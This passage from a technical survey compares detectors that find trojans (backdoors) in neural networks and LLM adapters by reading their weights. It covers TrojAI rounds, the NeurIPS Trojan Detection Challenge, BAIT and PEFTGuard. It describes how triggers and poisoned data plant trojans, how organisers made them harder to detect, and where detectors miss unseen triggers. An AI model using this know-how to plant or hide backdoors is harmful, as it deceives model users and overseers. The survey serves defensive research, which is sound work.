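The next table gives ICSI's results in seven rounds. The average model size is the size of each round's collection divided by the number of models in it. The results list the rounds by number and the collections by name, so the last two rounds are matched to their collections by date and subject.

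| Round | What the models do | Training models | Average model size | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | detect PDF malware | 120 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | detect objects in images | 121 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | play a simple game | 238 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | answer questions about a text | 120 | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | play a randomised version of the game | 222 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.23 |
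| 17 | detect Android malware | 120 | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | detect botnet traffic | 48 or 384 | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.97 |

(NIST made two versions of the botnet collection, and ICSI's results don't specify which one the team used.)

Five of the seven AUCs are at least 0.95, which is impressive for a method that needs no inputs and usually runs quickly. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to classify all the models in Round 12, but 34 hours in Round 13, where it computed many more features. Rounds 13 and 18 were weak in both AUC and cross-entropy. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every model would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. The detector did only slightly better than that in Round 13, and it did worse in Round 18.

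### Are trojans harder to find in larger models?

ICSI tested this by increasing the size of the models while keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. Detection got worse as the models grew. The team's explanation is that a small network has to change individual weights a lot to learn a trojan, while a large one can spread the trojan over many small changes. Task difficulty should matter too, since a large network with an easy task has many weights to spare.

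Reese and colleagues caution that other factors change with model size. A larger model has more layers and therefore more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting. Architecture may also affect how clearly trojans show, and they seem easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks.

The table supports the caution more than the size theory. The three rounds with models under 10 MB all have AUCs of 0.99, as the theory predicts. But ICSI's AUC was 0.95 on the question-answering models, which are the largest, and 0.75 on the object-detection models, which are about half that size. Similarly, the AUC was 0.95 on the game-playing models of Round 16 and 0.72 on the slightly smaller botnet models of Round 18.

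Fine-tuning probably explains some of this, because it makes a trojan's changes to the weights easier to spot. That may have helped with the question-answering models, but NIST also built its object detectors from public models, and the trojan detector did badly on those. Trojans in object detectors could have more varied effects, such as making an object disappear or moving its bounding box, so they may have left less consistent traces.

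### Why the order of neurons shouldn't matter

Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, 2x − 1), and the output is three times the first minus the second. For x = 2 the neurons give 2 and 3, so the output is 3 × 2 − 3 = 3.

Swapping the two neurons changes the first layer's weights from (1, 2) to (2, 1), its constants from (0, −1) to (−1, 0), and the output weights from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). Nearly every number in the file has moved, but the output is still 3, and it stays the same for every other x. A hidden layer with ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

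*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which uses this property to remove trojans, gives the general version. If W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and P_l is a matrix that reorders the layer's neurons, then replacing every W_l with

P_l · W_l · P_{l−1}ᵀ

leaves the function unchanged, provided that the inputs and outputs keep their own order. The rows of each matrix move with the layer's own neurons, and its columns move with the neurons of the layer before.

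Any detector that treats "the weight in row 3, column 5" as a feature has a problem, because when two models start from different random weights, the neuron in row 3 of one has no particular relation to the neuron in row 3 of the other. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose without affecting the trojan.

The simplest remedy is to use features that don't depend on the order of a layer's neurons. ICSI's whole-layer statistics meet this requirement, since a layer's mean, maximum and singular values stay the same however its neurons are arranged. Statistics for individual channels keep their values but can change places in the feature list. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, remove the dependence on order by sorting each layer's weights before classifying them.

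### SRI's order-invariant networks

SRI wanted a detector that could learn its own order-independent features instead of relying on hand-picked ones such as the mean or maximum. The team first asked what general form such features can take.

Take a function of three inputs and write it as a polynomial up to the second order:

f(x₀, x₁, x₂) = a + Σ b_i x_i + Σ c_ij x_i x_j

There is one constant a, three coefficients b_i and nine coefficients c_ij, which makes 13 parameters. Now require that f give the same answer for every ordering of the inputs. Swapping x₀ and x₁ turns b₀x₀ + b₁x₁ into b₀x₁ + b₁x₀, and the two can only be equal for all inputs if b₀ = b₁. Trying the other swaps shows that all three b's must be the same. By the same reasoning, the coefficients of the squares x₀², x₁² and x₂² must share one value, c₀, and those of the mixed products must share another, c₁. Only four parameters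 are left:

f = a + b Σx_i + (c₀ − c₁) Σx_i² + c₁ (Σx_i)²

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, in any order, the three sums are 6, 14 and 36. The figure of 13 slightly overstates the saving, because c₀₁ and c₁₀ multiply the same product and an ordinary polynomial of this kind has only ten distinct parameters. But the saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the team's method counts 10,101 parameters without the requirement and still only four with it. A detector with fewer parameters needs fewer example models to learn from.

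A second-order polynomial is too simple to be a good detector, so SRI built a deep network from operations that respect the same symmetry. Each block expands every weight into several numbers, combines them across rows and columns, and mixes the results. The combining step includes row averages, column averages and products such as

Y_ij = Σ_k Σ_l X_ik · X_lk · X_lj

In matrix notation this is X Xᵀ X, whose singular values are the cubes of X's. So the network gets much the same information as ICSI's singular values provide, but learns how to use it during training.

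The team also required the detector to ignore the order of the layers. A detector that treats layers as an unordered collection can accept architectures with different numbers of layers, and SRI hoped this would help on unfamiliar ones. But unlike reordering neurons, swapping a network's second and fourth layers normally changes what it computes, so a detector that ignores layer order loses information. The team admits that treating layer order as irrelevant is a strong assumption and may not hold.

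### Four detectors on the PDF round

The models in the PDF round were small networks with two to seven layers. Each took 135 numbers describing a PDF file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects, and classified the file as harmless or malicious. NIST trained them on 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones.

To insert a trojan, NIST first identified the inputs that mattered most to a clean model. The trigger set between 3 and 30 of them to values that were either very common or very rare in the data. NIST added the trigger to some of the harmless files, kept their labels unchanged, and trained a new model on the modified data. The model could then learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, which would let malware with the trigger through. NIST also checked that a real PDF could have the altered values.

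SRI submitted two versions of its weight detector. The first used hand-designed histograms. For each layer, it counted how many weights and eigenvalues fell into each of 100 ranges, then passed the counts to an order-invariant network. The second gave the network the raw weights. SRI also submitted a detector that used gradients, which measure how much a model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It computed them on inputs containing possible triggers and also summarised them as histograms.

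These are the results for SRI's three detectors and ICSI's.

| Detector | Who chose the features | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, histograms of weights | designers | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| SRI, raw weights | training | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| SRI, histograms of gradients | designers | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| ICSI, weight statistics | designers | 0.99 | 0.15 |

SRI concludes that learning from raw weights "can outperform certain manually designed signatures". The learned features beat one set of designed features from the same team, but lost to another set from that team and to ICSI's.

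### Whether the test models were the same

The comparison with ICSI is valid only if both teams judged the same kind of models. The final report lists ICSI's results under "Round 12" and SRI's under "cyber-pdf-dec2022", but both names refer to the same round. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) labels the holdout set of cyber-pdf-dec2022 as the "Round 12 Holdout Dataset".

It is less certain that they were scored on the same 120 models, because the round had separate training, test and holdout sets of that size. SRI describes its results as leaderboard submissions, while ICSI doesn't specify which set its table covers. ICSI's figures probably come from the public leaderboard too, since it reports AUC, cross-entropy and total running time, which NIST's *Results*, a guide to the site, lists as leaderboard columns.

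The comparison would still be reasonable if ICSI used the holdout set instead, because those models came from the same process. It would be unfair only if the score came from the training models. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 0.19 gap between the two detectors, since an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04 with about 60 clean and 60 trojaned models.

Teams could submit repeatedly, and the leaderboard's main table showed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy. Any of these figures may therefore be the best of several attempts, and the number of attempts may differ between teams. NIST also warns that a score on one dataset doesn't show how good a detector is in general.

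### Why learning beat one set of features and lost to another

The histograms were probably a poor summary of the weights for detecting trojans. Suppose a trojan doubles the largest of a layer's 13,500 weights. The maximum, one of ICSI's statistics, also doubles. In the histogram, only that one weight moves to another range, and nothing changes if it was already in the last range. Histograms also discard every relation between weights in the same row or column. A network that reads the raw weights can recover these relations, which is a plausible reason for its higher AUC. SRI itself suspects that the histograms don't hold enough information.

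One likely reason the raw-weight network lost to ICSI is that SRI designed it to ignore which layer is which. ICSI summarises each layer separately, so its classifier can learn that an odd value matters much more in the first layer than in the last. SRI's network can't learn this. In this round, the trigger set some of the 135 inputs to particular values, so the first layer, where each column of weights belongs to one input, seems a particularly good place to look for signs of a trojan.

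The small number of examples must also have made training harder for SRI's network, which had to learn both the statistics and how to combine them from 120 models. ICSI's classifier used the same 120 models but only had to learn how to combine statistics that people already considered useful.

Neither team ran the experiments that would separate these causes. SRI could have given its network the layer order, or ICSI could have fed its statistics to SRI's network. Without such experiments, we know from the 0.99 that ICSI's whole detector was better, but we don't know which part made it better.

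The gradient detector is easier to interpret because SRI also built the raw-weight network and used the same type of classifier for both. Its features were histograms, and SRI got 0.91 with them, compared with 0.80 with learned features. But the gradients contain information that the weights alone don't, because they depend on inputs that may set off the trojan. On an image-classification round, the same change raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90. On the object detectors of Round 13, where the candidate triggers may not have worked, it gave 0.51. So for SRI, a better source of information helped more than learning the features, as long as the source was available.

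The choice of features hardly mattered in Round 14. On its simple game-playing models, SRI's weight histograms had an AUC of 0.98 and ICSI's statistics had an AUC of 0.99.

### Memory and training models

SRI tried its raw-weight network only on the PDF round, because the models there were tiny. The team reports that ten layers with 1,000 × 1,000 weights each were too large for a 24 GB graphics card.

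Ten million weights at four bytes each take up only 40 MB, but SRI's detector expands each weight into many numbers before combining them. With the settings in SRI's sample code, one intermediate step holds 128 numbers per weight, or about 5 GB in total, and training has to keep several such steps in memory at once. A ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights, so even an ordinary image classifier would be difficult to process. ICSI's method reduces each layer to a short list of statistics before any learning starts, and the length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the layer unless the team uses channel statistics.

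Researchers outside TrojAI had already shown that detectors trained on raw weights can work well when there are enough examples. In *MLDS* (2021), classifiers learned from the weights of 800 normal and 800 trojaned networks of each type. They were mostly accurate on four of the five types but did poorly on the fifth, SingleInvert, for which a two-dimensional plot of the weights also showed no separation between normal and trojaned networks.

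Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained a network to detect trojans in other networks from their weights. They used about 4,000 clean and trojaned CIFAR-10 classifiers, roughly 33 times as many example models as TrojAI provided for the PDF round. The detector was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. The team claims only "some success" on other kinds of trigger, which is a familiar pattern for learned detectors.

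Designed weight statistics have also worked well outside TrojAI. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that they perfectly separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. Adapters are small add-ons that modify a language model.

### Giving the detector the structure of the network

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) supports the suspicion that SRI lost something by ignoring layer order. It compares five ways of detecting trojans from the weights of ResNet18 models. One uses weight statistics, as ICSI does. Two are "flat" networks that treat the whole model as one large graph of connected parameters. The other two are hierarchical networks that process the individual parameters, then summarise each layer, then analyse a smaller graph of how the layers connect.

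The experiment used three attacks: BadNets' patch triggers, faint patterns blended into the whole image, and WaNet's slight warping. Both flat networks detected models trojaned with patches but failed on the other two attacks. The better hierarchical network separated clean from trojaned models almost perfectly for all three attacks and outperformed the other four methods overall, including the one based on weight statistics.

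So a network that learns its features from raw weights can beat hand-picked statistics, at least when the models share one architecture and the attacks were also in its training set. The hierarchical networks, whose designers built in the layers of a neural network and the connections between them, did better than flat networks trained on the same weights and examples. This structure is general knowledge about neural networks and requires no guess about triggers, so it is a much safer assumption than a small patch or a single target class. But it still came from the designers, and the flat networks, which lacked it, failed on two of the three attacks.

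## Linear classifiers on raw weights in detection competitions

The designers of the hierarchical networks built a lot of knowledge about neural networks into their detector. Huster and colleagues, a team mostly from the TrojAI contractor Peraton, instead applied one of the simplest standard classifiers directly to a model's weights and looked at how little else the classifier needed.

An experiment on ResNet models from TrojAI's Round 11, an image-classification round, gave the team a reason to distrust intuitions about weights. One might expect a trojaned model to have larger weights overall, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The team used a standard measure of a layer's size, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and found that clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a cut-off on this measure was right only half the time. A random forest that received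 the measure for every layer separately was right 64% of the time on new models, so the sizes did contain information about trojans, but not the overall increase that the intuition predicted.

### One coefficient per weight

The classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each of the model's weights by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability p that the model is trojaned:

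p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of the model's weights, w is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. With two weights of 0.3 and −0.1, coefficients of 4 and −6, and b = −1, the total is 1.2 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, which gives p = 0.69. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy over the example models plus a penalty on large coefficients. The team set the penalty's strength by testing on held-out example models.

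A linear classifier on raw weights requires no assumptions about triggers, but it limits the rules the detector can express. Increasing a given weight can move the score in only one direction, so the classifier can't treat both unusually high and unusually low values of that weight as suspicious. It also can't directly express the rule behind the final-layer test, which is that any one class stands out from the others.

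The classifier also needs every model to have the same list of weights, so the team trained a separate one for each architecture.

### Preparing the weights

A network can have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, but a TrojAI round typically provided fewer than a hundred example models per architecture. Huster and colleagues therefore had to shorten the list of weights before training their classifier.

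They first selected whole tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a network's layers. A normalisation layer may have 64 values and a language model's table of word vectors 20 million, so most of the selected weights could come from the table even if the layer was more informative. To prevent this, the team trained a small classifier on each tensor, ranked the tensors by their classifiers' performance on held-out models, and kept the best 25. Then they scored each weight in those tensors by how far its AUC was from 0.5 and kept the top 1,000.

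Selecting so few weights from so many is risky. Suppose a network has ten million weights that have nothing to do with trojans, and the defender has 20 clean and 20 trojaned examples. By chance, roughly a thousand of those weights would have an AUC above 0.85 or below 0.15 on those 40 models. Only a test on new models can show whether the selected weights help detect trojans.

The next two steps work best together. NIST made most of TrojAI's image and language models by fine-tuning public ones, so the team subtracted the public model's weights from each suspect model's. They then divided each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone moves every model by the same amount, which doesn't affect whether a linear rule can separate them. But when it comes first, the division rescales the changes from fine-tuning rather than the full weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights by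 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 in one model, and by 0.02, −0.04 and 0.06 in another. After division, both lists become 0.49, −0.97 and 1.46. The classifier then compares the pattern of the changes and ignores their overall size, which can depend on irrelevant factors such as the length of training.

The last, optional step is to sort each tensor's weights from smallest to largest, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A layer with weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 becomes −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, and any reordering of its neurons gives the same list. The last entry is now always the largest weight. The minimum, maximum and median that ICSI chose by hand are all entries in this list, but here the classifier learns which entries matter. However, sorting discards each weight's original position. The team also tried more elaborate ways to handle neuron order, including matching neurons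 across models, but none reliably did better.

### Results in TrojAI

The table shows AUCs on NIST's secret test models. The base version uses everything except sorting, and each of the next three rows changes one thing.

| Version | Round 10, object detection | Round 11, image classification | Round 13, object detection | Round 14, game | Round 15, question answering | Round 16, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
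| Base | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| No public model subtracted | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| No selection of tensors | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Sorting added | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Best entry by another method | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The base version matched or beat every competing method on three of the six rounds and came close on a fourth. This is a strong result because competitors could tailor their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same procedure throughout. Each preparation step helped modestly. Normalisation isn't in the table, but adding it to an otherwise identical version raised the AUC on Round 15 from 0.83 to 0.91.

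The method also needs about 50 examples per classifier, by the team's estimate. Round 9 had only about 23 training models for each of its nine combinations of language task and architecture, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the team added the round's test models to the training set and evaluated on the holdout set, the average AUC was still only 0.77.

### Round 13 and the detector that won it

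On Round 13, all seven versions of the linear method had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. Huster and colleagues attribute these results to a difference between the training and test models. Round 13 was more varied than Round 10, which had two architectures, one set of photographs, and triggers that could change an object's label or make the object disappear. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* (2023), the data page for Round 13, lists three architectures and images ranging from artificial traffic signs on street scenes to aerial photographs. Triggers in that round could also move an object's bounding box or add an object that wasn't there.

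The number of training models can't be the whole problem in Round 13. It had about 40 per architecture, but so did Round 15, where the linear method scored 0.97. The difference is that all the Round 15 models did one task. In Round 13, 40 models per architecture would include about 20 trojaned ones, or five for each effect, spread over several kinds of image. Even if NIST drew the training and test models from the same population, samples that small could easily differ from each other.

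The scores were also overconfident. The base version's cross-entropy was 1.14, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have given 0.69. The team had tuned the penalty on held-out training models, which should have kept the scores close to 0.5 if the classifier had learned nothing that generalized to those models. So it had probably learned a pattern that held among the training models but not among the test models. Alternatively, the team may have selected the 1,000 weights before setting any models aside, in which case chance patterns would have looked real in the held-out models too.

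The entry that reached 0.93 was a hand-designed trigger-inversion detector. Cheng, Shen and colleagues explain in *ODSCAN* that inverting triggers is much harder for object detectors than for image classifiers. One common architecture considers 8,732 candidate boxes in every image and usually reports fewer than ten. A trigger could affect any of the candidates in several ways.

The designers simplified the problem mainly by treating every effect as a change of label. For example, if a trigger seems to move a box, the original box has changed from "object" to "background", and a hidden box nearby has changed from "background" to "object". The detector picks likely pairs of original and target labels, searches for a small patch that causes the change in boxes near an object, and gradually concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It restricts the patch to simple polygons. It flags the model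 if the patch works on at least 60% of images with an average confidence of at least 0.8. The designers set both thresholds themselves. Scanning a model took about seven minutes.

These assumptions suited the competition, since NIST used polygon triggers and the same four effects. But the detector also worked on some trojans from outside the competition. In one attack, the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing in the same picture, with no added patch. Cheng and colleagues classified at least 95% of models correctly in each test of this attack, though each used only ten clean and ten trojaned models.

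They suggest that Round 10 was uniform enough for detectors trained on example models to learn its common patterns, which then did not carry over to Round 13. Their evidence is weak. They suspected that the top entry in Round 10 was partly such a detector, but Reese and colleagues report that it was a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group. The linear method's results support the suggestion much better, because the same procedure scored 0.96 in Round 10 and 0.52 in Round 13. But not every detector that reads weights fell that far, and the one based on ICSI's statistics still scored 0.75.

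### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Similar methods were even more successful in a separate competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 3,000 networks made for the main detection track, which were split equally into training, validation and test sets. The networks classified digits, traffic signs or small photographs, with either 10 or 100 classes for the photographs. Half of the networks were trojaned. The triggers were random black-and-white patches or faint patterns over the whole image, and each trigger made the network assign any input containing it to a single target class.

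To make the trojans harder to detect than usual, the organisers fine-tuned clean networks instead of training trojaned ones from scratch, and added penalties that kept the resulting networks similar to clean ones. They also trained each network to respond only to its exact trigger, which makes detection harder for methods that search for an approximate substitute.

Among existing detectors, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.74, MNTD had 0.63, and ABS, which looks for neurons that respond abnormally to stimulation, also had 0.63. The winning team had 0.9998. Its three members worked for the trading company Exness, whose *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) lists their jobs as quantitative analyst in fraud prevention, business data scientist and machine-learning engineer.

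The Exness team trained simple regression models on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights, much as ICSI did in TrojAI. Mazeika and colleagues report that this worked well on the digit networks and both kinds of photograph network. They don't mention the traffic-sign networks, which were vision transformers, and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network. In the final round, a team from Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 1.00 after applying a time-series classifier directly to the weights. The organisers made the trojaned models for that round with a method from a separate track, where teams competed to make trojans that were hard to detect.

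### When sorting helps

Huster and colleagues also ran their method on the Challenge's networks, using the labelled training set and repeatedly holding out 10% of it for testing. The table compares these results with a similar breakdown of TrojAI's Round 11. "Random" means that the networks, or the clean networks that the organisers later trojaned, started training from random weights.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
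|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, digits, convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge, photographs in 10 classes, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, photographs in 100 classes, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge, traffic signs, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | public model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
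| Round 11, vision transformer | public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The starting weights explain most of this. Fine-tuning usually changes a network only slightly, so a neuron in row 3 of the public model has much the same function in every copy. If trojans tend to lower a particular weight in that row, the unsorted classifier can learn this, and sorting destroys the information. In networks that start from different random weights, a weight's position is only noise, and sorting removes it. Sorting may also help when the target class varies, since it puts an unusually large weight at the end of the list whichever class the weight belongs to.

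The explanation has exceptions. Classifiers reached a perfect AUC with unsorted weights on the 100-class photographs and on Round 14's game-playing models, which also started from random weights. Perhaps those trojans moved many of a layer's weights in the same direction, so it didn't matter which ones the classifier used.

The size of the loss on fine-tuned models is also uncertain. On TrojAI's leaderboard, the sorted version had an AUC of 0.99 on Round 11 as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 on two of the round's three architectures. The loss is clearer in Round 15, where sorting lowered the leaderboard AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

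A detector that starts from raw weights still depends on its designers' choices about preprocessing. Someone who had worked only on Round 11 would have had no reason to sort the weights, and the resulting detector would have been useless on the Challenge's digit networks. A defender with enough labelled models could try the detector with and without sorting and keep the better version, but only because somebody had already thought of sorting. These choices concern how people train networks rather than what triggers look like, and they are easier to check. A buyer can often tell whether a model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one by comparing the weights, but has no comparable way to learn the size of an unknown trigger.

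### New triggers on Fashion-MNIST

To test whether the method works on unfamiliar triggers, Huster and colleagues trained 400 models from random weights on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Some trojans used a checkerboard as the trigger and others a faint watermark. Both worked every time without lowering accuracy on clean images. They trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other, using different clean models for training and testing.

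| Network | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector must have learned something the two kinds of trojan share. This is good evidence that a learned rule can work on triggers outside its training set. Just 20 sorted models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 when the training and test models had the same mix of triggers.

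Only the trigger changed in this test. The same team trained all the models on the same pictures and in the same two architectures. Both triggers were fixed patterns that always worked, so the test doesn't cover triggers that depend on the image or trojans that work only some of the time. AUC also can't show whether a cut-off chosen for one trigger would suit the other, and MNTD failed on exactly this point when Qiu and colleagues retested it.

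### Trojans, or one team's way of making them?

Huster and colleagues conclude that linear methods can reliably separate clean and trojaned models if the weights are properly aligned. Their results support this within a single collection of models. Their procedure for building a detector worked across many rounds, but it produced a different detector each time. For example, a classifier for the fine-tuned ResNets of Round 11 has coefficients for 1,000 positions in one public ResNet, and there is no reason to expect those positions to matter in a ResNet trained from scratch.

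The Challenge's near-perfect scores are even harder to interpret. The organisers made every trojaned network by training a clean one further, with extra penalties, and Mazeika and colleagues describe no equivalent extra training for the clean networks. A detector could therefore have scored very well by recognising the extra training rather than the trojan. MNTD's results on parameter attacks have the same problem.

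The competition's rules made this a greater concern. The organisers didn't allow participants to train their own trojaned networks, so that teams with more computing power wouldn't have an advantage. The only trojaned networks the winning classifiers learned from were therefore produced the same way as those in the test set. Mazeika and colleagues take the results as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. That may be true, but the mark could also come from their particular method. They could test this by giving the clean networks the same extra training on clean images and running the winning detectors again.

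The Fashion-MNIST experiment doesn't have this flaw, since all of its models, clean and trojaned, started from random weights. It suggests that poisoned training data leaves a trace of its own, at least in small networks. It doesn't show whether the detector responds to the hidden behaviour or only to an odd pattern in the training images. As a control for this, NIST included clean models in Round 13 whose makers had added triggers to the images without changing the correct answers. These models may have contributed to the linear method's failure in that round, but no published result separates their effect from that of the round's other complications.

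A buyer whose suspect model was fine-tuned from a known public model could make their own example models instead of relying on a competition's. The linear method needs about 50. The buyer would then have to choose the triggers, the share of poisoned data and the length of training, and the classifier would learn the effects of those choices along with whatever trojans have in common.

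## Learned and hand-designed detectors for language models

Making example models takes a lot of computation and storage when the model being tested is a large language model. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the 50 examples that Huster and colleagues' linear method needs would fill about 700 GB, and designers would have to train each one. Some designers instead train detectors on adapters, which are small enough for a team to make thousands of them. Others write a rule by hand that needs no example models.

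### What changes when the output is text

Many detectors for classifiers check each class in turn. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, and MM-BD finds each class's largest margin. A language model has no fixed list of classes to check. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an attacker can choose any sequence of tokens as the output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who designed the detector *BAIT* (2025), give the example of Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A seven-token output could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹, so a detector can't run a separate search for each one.

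Finding the trigger would be hard even if the defender knew the output, since an optimiser can't adjust words gradually. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the output in the right order. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the output together, and their average AUCs were between 0.60 and 0.64. On one trojaned model, four of the methods finished with a loss of about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output give a loss of 0.1.

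Some ordinary words also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards calling a review positive. A search for words that produce "positive" will find it in a clean model too, so the detector has to exclude words with a strong natural link to the suspected output.

### Adapters

An adapter leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a correction to some of them. In LoRA, a widely used method, a layer with the weight matrix W₀ computes

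y = W₀x + BAx

Only B and A change during training. In Llama-2-7B, W₀ can be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. B is then 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W₀.

People share adapters separately from the models they modify. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public repository Hugging Face held more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. An attacker can train a trojan into an adapter and upload it, and anyone who adds it to a clean model then has a trojaned one. Because adapters are small, training a trojaned one takes little compute, whether for an attacker or for a defender who needs examples.

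### How PEFTGuard reads an adapter

PEFTGuard is a learned detector that takes only the adapter's weights and never runs the language model. It first multiplies the adapter's two matrices, B and A. The product is 4,096 by 4,096 whatever the rank, so adapters of different ranks become the same size. Multiplying also removes an arbitrary ordering, much like that of neurons in a hidden layer, because swapping two columns of B and the matching rows of A changes both matrices but not their product.

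In most of the experiments, the adapters modify the query and value weight matrices in each of the model's 32 attention layers. This gives 64 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. PEFTGuard stacks these matrices like the colour channels of an image. A convolutional layer shrinks the stack, and a few ordinary layers then classify the adapter as clean or trojaned.

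The detector's accuracy depends heavily on how it shrinks the grids. On adapters trained to classify news, Sun and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 98% to 50% when they replaced the convolutional layer with one that only takes averages, and to 89% with one that only takes maximums. The detector probably benefits from information about where in the grids a change occurs. Adapters for the same base model all correct the same weights, so row 3, column 5 has the same meaning in every example. Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier had this advantage on fine-tuned copies of public models.

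To train and test the detector, the team made PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters. Most of them modify Llama-2-7B, and the largest base model is Llama-2-13B. Attackers' examples made up 5% of the training data for each trojaned adapter. For film reviews and news items, the team used four kinds of trigger:

- a rare word such as "cf"
- a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends
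- a particular sentence structure
- a biblical writing style.

The trigger makes the model classify any review as positive or any news item as "World". Other trojans in the collection make the model answer a question with "idiot" or write toxic text.

### Results on familiar trojans

PEFTGuard was very accurate when the test adapters were like its training adapters. On eleven combinations of dataset and trigger for Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was at least 98.3% and its AUC at least 0.98. It also needed few examples. Its accuracy on one kind of toxic-text trojan was 97% with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

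On those toxic-text trojans, a version of MNTD had an AUC of 0.51, compared with 1.00 for PEFTGuard. Both detectors learned from examples, so learning alone doesn't account for the difference. MNTD used the model's internal representation of a few tuned inputs, while PEFTGuard used the adapter's weights. On a small model that classifies film reviews, MNTD had an AUC of 0.94.

PEFTGuard can detect trojans that rarely work. In adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, the toxic-text trigger worked only 11% of the time, but a detector trained on other AdaLoRA adapters classified them perfectly. This helps a buyer who wants to avoid any adapter trained on poisoned data, but it suggests that the detector responds to traces of that data whether or not the adapter has learned the hidden behaviour.

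### Unseen triggers

Sun and colleagues then trained the detector on one kind of trigger and tested it on the other three, using the news adapters. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then the AUC.

| Training trigger | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.67 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.66 |
| Fixed sentence | 54% / 0.85 | 98% / 1.00 | 54% / 0.89 | 64% / 0.97 |
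| Sentence structure | 57% / 0.83 | 61% / 0.85 | 99% / 1.00 | 95% / 0.99 |
| Biblical style | 50% / 0.80 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 |

Across the twelve tests on an unseen trigger, accuracy averages 57% and AUC 0.82. The clean adapters came from the same collection in every test, and each detector classified them almost perfectly when the trigger was familiar. Nearly all the errors must therefore be missed trojans, so a detector with 50% accuracy here would label almost every trojaned adapter as clean.

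The AUCs are much better than the accuracies because the cut-off was in the wrong place, as it was for MNTD in Qiu and colleagues' tests. A defender who has never seen the new trigger has no obvious way to choose a better cut-off.

The team then trained on three kinds of trigger at once and added a penalty that makes the network represent all trojaned adapters similarly, whatever their trigger. They also averaged the weights of three separately trained detectors. With these changes, accuracy on the fourth, unseen kind of trigger was much higher, between 90% and 95%, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99.

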